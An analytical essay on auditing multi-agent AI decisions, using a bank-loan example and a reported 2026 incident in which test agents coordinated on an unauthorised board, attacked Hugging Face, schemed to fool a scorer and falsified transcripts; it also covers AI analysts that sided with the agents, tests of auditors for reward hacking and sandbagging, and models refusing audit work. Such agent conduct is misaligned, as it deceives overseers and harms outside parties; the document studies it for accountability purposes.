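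A log can show compliance with the rule "repayments may not exceed 35 per cent of income" even when the recorded income is wrong. The method also works only for rules that, like this one, a program can apply mechanically, so it cannot check a rule such as "lend responsibly".

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is too strong in Bovens's sense of accountability, because a supervisor can question a bank that kept no records and fine it for that failure. But she could not judge how the bank handled this loan or tell which team made the mistake. Nian and colleagues also count a software component as a responsible party, so a log could meet all five conditions while naming only the review agent and no person or department behind it.

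### Tests of checking, logging and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of tests, all using tools that team members had developed. One tool searched the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, rating 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. A system with such flaws may well produce unreliable logs, but the search did not examine the logs themselves. Several of the projects are research code, so the results are weak evidence about software that a bank would use.

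A second tool, Aegis, gives better evidence on whether detailed logging is practical. It intercepts each tool call before the call runs, checks it against a set of rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the same step, it records the call's full details and the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). With only 48 attacks tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and real attackers could adapt to the tool.

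Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. Nian and colleagues compare this with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically needs to respond, so the added delay is a weak reason not to keep a log. But Aegis recorded only which agent made a call and in which session, not the full chain of agents that had passed the task along. In a system with several agents, an auditor often needs that chain most.

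The third tool is designed to identify which agent wrote each part of a text when the logs are gone. It slightly shifts each agent's word choice according to a secret key, leaving patterns that someone with the key can look for later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its score fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. If that score is a simple share of correct attributions, it is no better than random guessing among four agents.

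Even a perfect version would show only who wrote which passage. It could not restore a missing field or show that someone had altered the text. Nian and colleagues also concede they have not fully audited any deployed system, so nobody yet knows whether logs that meet all five conditions help auditors reach better verdicts.

### The loan's record, field by field

Suppose the income agent opens the payslip and recommends refusal, while the policy agent relies on the extracted figure and recommends approval. The review agent approves the loan, the bank pays out the money, and the borrower misses a repayment six months later. The table shows a record of this decision and, for each field, what an investigator could not establish without it.

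| Field | Entry for this loan | Question with no answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scan of the payslip, extracted income of €5,200, documents each agent opened | Did the customer or the bank's software introduce the wrong figure? |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact model, instructions and settings of each agent | Which other loans did the same set-up handle? |
| Proposals | Policy agent: approve, because repayments are 27 per cent of income | Which agent recommended the loan, and on what grounds? |
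| Objections | Income agent: refuse, because the payslip reads €3,200 | Did the system contain a warning before the bank paid? |
| Decision rule | Version 12: the review agent reads both opinions and decides | Why did one approval prevail over one refusal? |
| Reviewer's verdict | Approve, because the income meets the limit | Did the reviewer answer the objection? |
| Human owner | Head of consumer lending, who approved version 12 | Who must explain the rule? |
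| Action | Payment order for €60,000, with time, account and authorisation | Did the order match what the reviewer approved? |
| Result | Payment completed, first repayment missed after six months | Did the money leave the bank, and what happened to the borrower? |

Losing the objection would probably do the most damage, because the rest of the file would look like an ordinary approval and the bank might tell its supervisor, in good faith, that nothing in the system had detected the error. If the human owner's name were missing, the supervisor could still question the bank as a whole. Without the model and prompt versions, the bank might correct this loan and miss hundreds of others with the same fault.

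With a single agent, a bank could log one entry instead of separate proposals, an objection and a verdict. Multi-agent review therefore requires more record-keeping, and an investigator has more to use only after the bank has made those extra records.

The decision rule needs its own field because the agents' opinions alone do not determine the outcome. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six agents assess six technical proposals, then changed only the rule for combining the assessments. One version accepted two proposals, and a revised version accepted three. An auditor who had the assessments but didn't know which version of the rule was used could not have explained the additional acceptance. The study was a single small trial, but this point doesn't depend on its size.

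De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also warn that an average can hide an objection, because high scores from other agents can offset it. Suppose the three loan agents score an application 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and the bank approves anything that averages at least 6. The average is 6.7, so the bank approves the loan. If the log keeps only the average, all three agents appear to have mildly approved, although one gave a 2 because it had read the payslip. The log should therefore record each score and the reason for it.

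An audit trail needs to record people's decisions in the same detail. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for work that people and agents share. In its main example, an agent drafts a customer's refund, and a reviewer changes the amount and gives goodwill as the reason. The new amount exceeds a limit, so another reviewer has to join the decision. CHAP can record the exact change and the reason for it, where many systems would save only the final text. It also distinguishes a participant who declines to decide from one who doesn't respond in time. If a loan officer declined to approve the €60,000 payment, that would be a warning, but a missed deadline might only mean that she was away.

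CHAP is still a draft, and its creators work for the company that publishes it. Two versions of the software pass the same technical tests, which shows that separate programs can exchange the records correctly. The tests don't measure whether the records help an auditor or a customer.

### Why separate logs need causal links

In many systems, each agent or tool writes its own log. Timestamps can put the entries roughly in order, but they do not show what an agent had read when it decided. Suppose the income agent's objection is stamped 10:02:14 and the review agent's approval 10:02:15. The reviewer may have read the objection before approving, or the objection may have arrived too late. If the two computers' clocks differ by a few seconds, the approval may even have come first.

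Along with a shared case number, each entry needs to list the earlier entries that its author received, because the case number only links entries from the same case.

| Entry | Event | Earlier entries received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank stores the scanned payslip | None |
| 2 | Software extracts an income of €5,200 | 1 |
| 3 | Policy agent recommends approval | 2 |
| 4 | Income agent objects that the payslip reads €3,200 | 1, 2 |
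| 5 | Review agent approves the loan | 3 |
| 6 | Payment software transfers €60,000 | 5 |

Entry 5 links to the policy agent's recommendation but not to the income agent's objection. The reviewer therefore approved the loan without seeing the objection, although version 12 of the rule required it to read both opinions. The bank should question whoever built the connection between the agents. If entry 5 had linked to both entries 3 and 4, the reviewer would have received the objection and approved the loan anyway. In that case, the bank should question the owner of the review agent's instructions. The six events are the same in both cases, so the bank needs the links to tell whom to question.

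If the bank discovers that entry 2 is wrong, it can also follow these links forwards to every recommendation and payment that relied on it. Nian and colleagues point out that current records usually show what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer the connections.

The software that delivers the messages should write the links. If the agents write them, a reviewer might list a document it never opened. Even an accurate link proves only that a message was among the reviewer's inputs. It is harder to establish whether the message influenced the verdict, since an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

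### What a hash chain can prove

The bank controls the log and may have reason to change it after a bad loan. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At level 1, people can add entries but can't delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches it. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

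hash 4 = H(entry 4, hash 3)

hash 5 = H(entry 5, hash 4)

Suppose an employee changes the figure in the income agent's objection in entry 4 from €3,200 to €5,200. When an auditor recalculates hash 4, the result won't match the stored hash. The employee could replace the stored hash too, but then hash 5 and every hash after it would be wrong.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by falsifying an entry and recalculating all the later codes, so that the chain stays consistent. They could also delete the last few entries, and the remaining chain would still look intact. To prevent both, the bank can send the latest code every evening to an outside auditor, who does not need to see any loan files. If the bank later rewrites an entry from before that evening, its chain will no longer produce the code the auditor holds. Changes made before the evening's code is sent could still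 escape notice.

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign an entry, so an outsider can check it without relying on the bank's software. But if the bank holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. The top level on Nian and colleagues' scale therefore protects against outsiders and careless employees better than against the bank itself, unless somebody else keeps a copy of the codes or controls the key.

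Protecting a log from tampering doesn't ensure that the original entries are accurate. The scanning software wrongly recorded an income of €5,200, and a hash chain would preserve that error. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. An agent that writes its own entries could record a check it never made, and the false entry would still have a valid hash.

The remedy is separate sources for the same fact. If the review agent's entry reads "income verified", an auditor can look for a matching request in the document store's own log. If there is none, the agent probably did not open the payslip. The auditor can also compare the stored scan with the extracted figure, or ask the employer what the customer earned. The hash chain ensures that both logs still contain what they did on the day of the loan.

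### How much to keep

Storage is probably the smallest obstacle. Forty pages of agent messages contain about 120,000 characters, or 120 kilobytes of plain text. A million such files would take up about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The total grows if the log stores everything each agent received at each step, because the same documents appear repeatedly. A bank can avoid most of this growth by storing each document once and referring to it by its hash. Reading the record costs far more than storing it, which is another reason to put objections in a separate field.

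Privacy is a more serious reason to keep less. The loan's record contains a payslip and perhaps details of the customer's spending, and each copy could leak. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold, and the AI Act's retention rules allow that law to set a different period. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A bank that keeps full transcripts for the life of a four-year loan would need a further justification, such as its duties under financial law.

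Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but they do not show which of these would preserve enough evidence for an audit. Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to store the payslip outside the chain and only its hash inside, so that the bank can delete the payslip without breaking the chain. If the hashed data is as short as an income figure, the bank must add a long random number before calculating the hash. Otherwise, anyone could recover the figure by trying every plausible income. Once the payslip is deleted, an auditor can still establish that the bank held a document on that date, but not whether it showed an income of €3,200 or €5,200.

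A reasonable compromise is to keep the nine fields for as long as someone could dispute the loan, and the agents' full messages for a shorter time. The longer-lived record should include the income agent's objection and the part of the payslip that supports it. Software should copy the objection word for word, since an agent asked to summarise the discussion might soften or omit it. But if an investigator learns after two years that the agents had discussed something outside the nine fields, the messages will already have been deleted.

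Trade secrets mostly concern the supplier, which may refuse to hand over an agent's instructions because competitors could copy them or applicants could use them to manipulate the system. The bank's log can hold a version number and a hash of the instructions while the supplier keeps the text. In a dispute, the supplier shows the text to the supervisor in confidence, and the hash proves that this version handled the loan. The bank would have to put the supplier's duty to keep and disclose the text in the contract, along with a retention period longer than six months, before letting the agents approve any loans.

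## Attempts to reconstruct what agents did from their logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and nobody had asked the agents to review one another's decisions. They found a way to communicate anyway, and outsiders then had to work out from the records what each one had done. An auditor of the three loan agents would face the same problem on a far smaller scale. Most of the evidence in this section is about accountability, though tests of AI auditors also measure how well software catches misconduct.

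### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

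The investigators had a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Most of the entries were fragments of files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, they would take one person about thirty years to read full time, so the investigators had AI models do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI supplied free, but OpenAI did not pay for the investigation.

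The transcripts changed the explanation of why the agents had acted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's forensic analysis had counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, but a list of actions is weak evidence of why the agents took them.

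The investigators' findings depended heavily on which records OpenAI gave them. They began with about 80 selected transcripts and part of the board. OpenAI later added about 200 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders and found that most senders were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board, which raised coverage to just over 90 per cent.

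The investigators discovered only from this larger set that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent. With the earlier selection, they could have written a coherent report that was wrong on both points. A supervisor who receives a selection of loan files from a bank could use the same test by drawing messages at random and checking whether their senders appear in the files.

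### Who sent a message, and when

To estimate how complete the final set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for their origin. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely sender of six more. The estimate depends on the model's matches being correct, and the sample came only from the main board. Agents also used other channels, though the investigators believe these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

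The names on the messages were weaker evidence. Agents chose their own names, and any agent could post under any name. One accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys for digital signatures and signed 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had claimed the name first, but not which run of which model that was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could identify senders because the transcripts recorded the agents posting the messages. A bank can avoid most of this work if its software assigns the agents' identities instead of letting agents choose their own names.

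The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators used moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a reply from a website, to estimate when the actions in between took place. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test understates the method's error where they are sparse.

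That precision is enough to identify the afternoon when the agents turned to Hugging Face, but it would not be enough to tell whether the review agent approved the loan one second before or after the income agent objected.

Even a message with a known sender and time can mislead an auditor. The agents had adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to coordinate their work, and often obeyed them. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it within about 40 seconds. No agent replied, so it proceeded. The log contains a proposal and no objection, which looks like consent. To interpret the silence, an auditor would need to know whether any other agent had read the proposal in time.

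### Missing and falsified records

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early, and others had gaps because the agent's software environment restarted and erased recent entries. The investigators estimate that restarts alone erased the records of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after they found the board.

Falsification is a more serious problem for an auditor than missing entries, because a false entry is harder to notice than a gap. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those examined, the record of some actions did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The model that searched for them missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher.

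The investigators could not rule out falsification too subtle for them to notice. They argue that agents capable of hiding it completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and they found none. This argument is reasonable if the agents' skill improved in small steps, as it seems to have over those days. It would be less reassuring for agents that were already skilled at the start.

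The agents had a reason to tamper with their records, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Their written reasoning was about fooling that scorer, not people. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually check transcripts, but a bank that grades its agents on their logs would give them a similar incentive.

Some agents altered logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different system had written those. This supports the advice to keep the audit trail outside the agents' control. A hash chain would have preserved the 96 falsified records in the same way as the true ones. In October 2026, METR argued more broadly that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as security-critical infrastructure.

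### AI analysts that took the agents' side

The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for their analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and nearly all the others on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol directed other copies, searched the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but admit that they often had to defer to the model's conclusions.

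Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice either mistake for some time.

The investigators also found that the AI analyst often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

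So the second reviewer made the error worse by treating other agents' approval as authorisation. An auditor of the loan decision could make the same mistake if the file contained three approvals but no sign that any person had agreed to the rule behind them. Reviewers that resemble the agents they check tend to share their errors, but Wijk and colleagues could not measure how much that contributed here. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, and they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied.

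Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to counter AI, and writes that it "came up short". That seems too harsh a verdict on the investigation itself. Three people could not have covered this material in six days without AI analysts, and an AI search led them to the falsified records. The investigators themselves are more measured. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, and they are less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler case.

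One of the searches looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. This is a reason not to assume that one of many agents will report the others. However, nobody had assigned these agents to review each other, so the result does not show that agents given that job would stay silent.

### Tests of AI auditors

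The investigators could not calculate how often their analysts were wrong because they had no human judgments of the transcripts to compare against. In October 2025, METR published MALT, a collection of transcripts from advanced models' attempts at programming and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misconduct, and METR used those labels to test how well AI auditors identified the same cases.

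*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of the original auditors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The auditors looked for reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means cheating on the way a task is scored, as when OpenAI's o3 changed a scoring function to always give itself a passing grade. Sandbagging means hiding one's ability. When set to flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts when given METR's original instructions.

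These are good results, but as with reviewers that block actions, most flags are false alarms when real cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, the auditor would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so about one in seven of its 575 flags would be a real case. An investigator who treated every flag as a finding would usually be wrong, and one who cleared every unflagged transcript would miss 20 of the 100 real cases.

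The same auditor can still give a fair estimate of how often agents sandbag, because its errors are predictable on average:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of transcripts, so the estimate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1 per cent, which is correct. This calculation doesn't require knowing which flags were false. Hall and Thompson reach the same practical conclusion, that AI auditors are useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but not where an institution has to catch nearly every case.

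The estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate when misconduct is rare. If 1 per cent of transcripts contained sandbagging and the auditor flagged 4 per cent of innocent transcripts instead of the assumed 5, it would flag 4.76 per cent in total and the formula would give a share below zero. If 20 per cent contained sandbagging, the same error would only lower the estimate from 20 to about 19 per cent. The 80 per cent detection rate is also uncertain. Researchers usually produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning, so a model that hides its ability without being told to may be harder to catch.

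A banking supervisor could therefore use an AI auditor to estimate how often review agents approve loans without opening the payslip, provided that this happens fairly often and people have checked a sample of files. The auditor could also choose which files a person reads first. It could not determine whether a review agent had neglected a particular borrower's application.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

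The auditors in these tests judge one agent's transcript at a time. When a team of agents fails, an investigator also needs to know which agent made the decisive mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify that agent. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong.

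In one study, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The best method for finding it from the logs named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and using strong reasoning models did not solve the problem.

Later methods have improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West and colleagues had a model propose a cause, imagine a minimal correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure from 16.7 to 47.5 per cent for systems assembled by software, and from 12.1 to 29.3 per cent for systems built by hand. The method still picked the wrong step more than half the time in both cases.

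The investigators identified the sender of 93 of their 100 messages, since that information is somewhere in the records. Finding out which message mattered is much harder because it requires knowing what would have happened if a message had been different. If a system can be rerun from the disputed step, an investigator can test a correction directly, but the models' output varies randomly, so one rerun proves little.

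The definition also leaves out people and agents who matter for accountability. If the earliest decisive mistake by an agent was the policy agent's recommendation to approve the loan, the definition would exclude the review agent, which could have blocked the payment later, and the manager who let the review agent rule without seeing the payslip. A correct attribution can help an engineer decide what to repair first, but a supervisor deciding whom to question would need to look at everyone who could have stopped the loan.

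### Whether the investigators were a forum

In Bovens's terms, a forum can question an actor, judge its conduct and expose it to consequences. Wijk and colleagues questioned OpenAI by speaking in some depth with nine of its researchers and requesting data, and they published their conclusions. But OpenAI had agreed to the investigation voluntarily and decided much of what it would cover.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and collaboration. Six resembled questions METR had proposed earlier. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

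The investigators found that ExploitGym's design had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, because 30 to 40 per cent of its targets, by its developers' estimate, cannot be solved in the intended way. The question was fair, but the answer draws attention to the design of the test, and the agreed scope did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

According to The Decoder, METR had described what a full investigation of such an incident would need. The investigators had considerably less.

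| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
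| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This explains why the investigators could not use the model, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would behave the same way again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone. As a safeguard, the report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text points out. These terms were somewhat better than those of an earlier review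 by METR (2025), which needed OpenAI's approval before publication.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (*Fortune*, 2026). *Fortune* called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence. Outside researchers may also depend on a company's goodwill for access to the next incident, which would give them a reason to be gentle about this one.

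The investigators write that their work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and answering their questions openly.

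The reply is fairly convincing on the seven questions, because OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts after the investigators complained about gaps, and that set revealed the falsified records. The reply is less convincing on the scope, because candid answers to seven questions reveal little about matters that nobody was allowed to ask about. Two weeks after the report appeared, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further sites that other researchers had identified.

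The investigators could not sanction OpenAI. They could damage its reputation, which Bovens counts as a consequence, but only with findings that OpenAI allowed them to publish. Platformer pointed out that the company did not have to publish this much detail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the investigators' work as a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's own analysis, which is more accurate than calling it a "forum".

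The investigators' findings could still help a body with more power, as an ombudsman's recommendations do. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive to answer 16 questions by 1 October, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter with a deadline of 24 September. A letter with the same deadline, published by Capitol Releases (2026), asks whether OpenAI restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. METR's president submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. In this setting, the senators are demanding an account and the investigators are more like expert witnesses.

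According to the investigators' timeline, heavy activity by agents caused a failure in one of OpenAI's internal systems on 4 July, and the company paused some of its tests while it looked into the cause. It approved restarting them on 7 July, and the agents behind the attack began running that evening. The senators would have reason to ask who at OpenAI approved the restart, and what that person knew about the messages agents had already been leaving for one another in June. Their seven questions covered the agents' conduct before and after the restart, but neither of these points.
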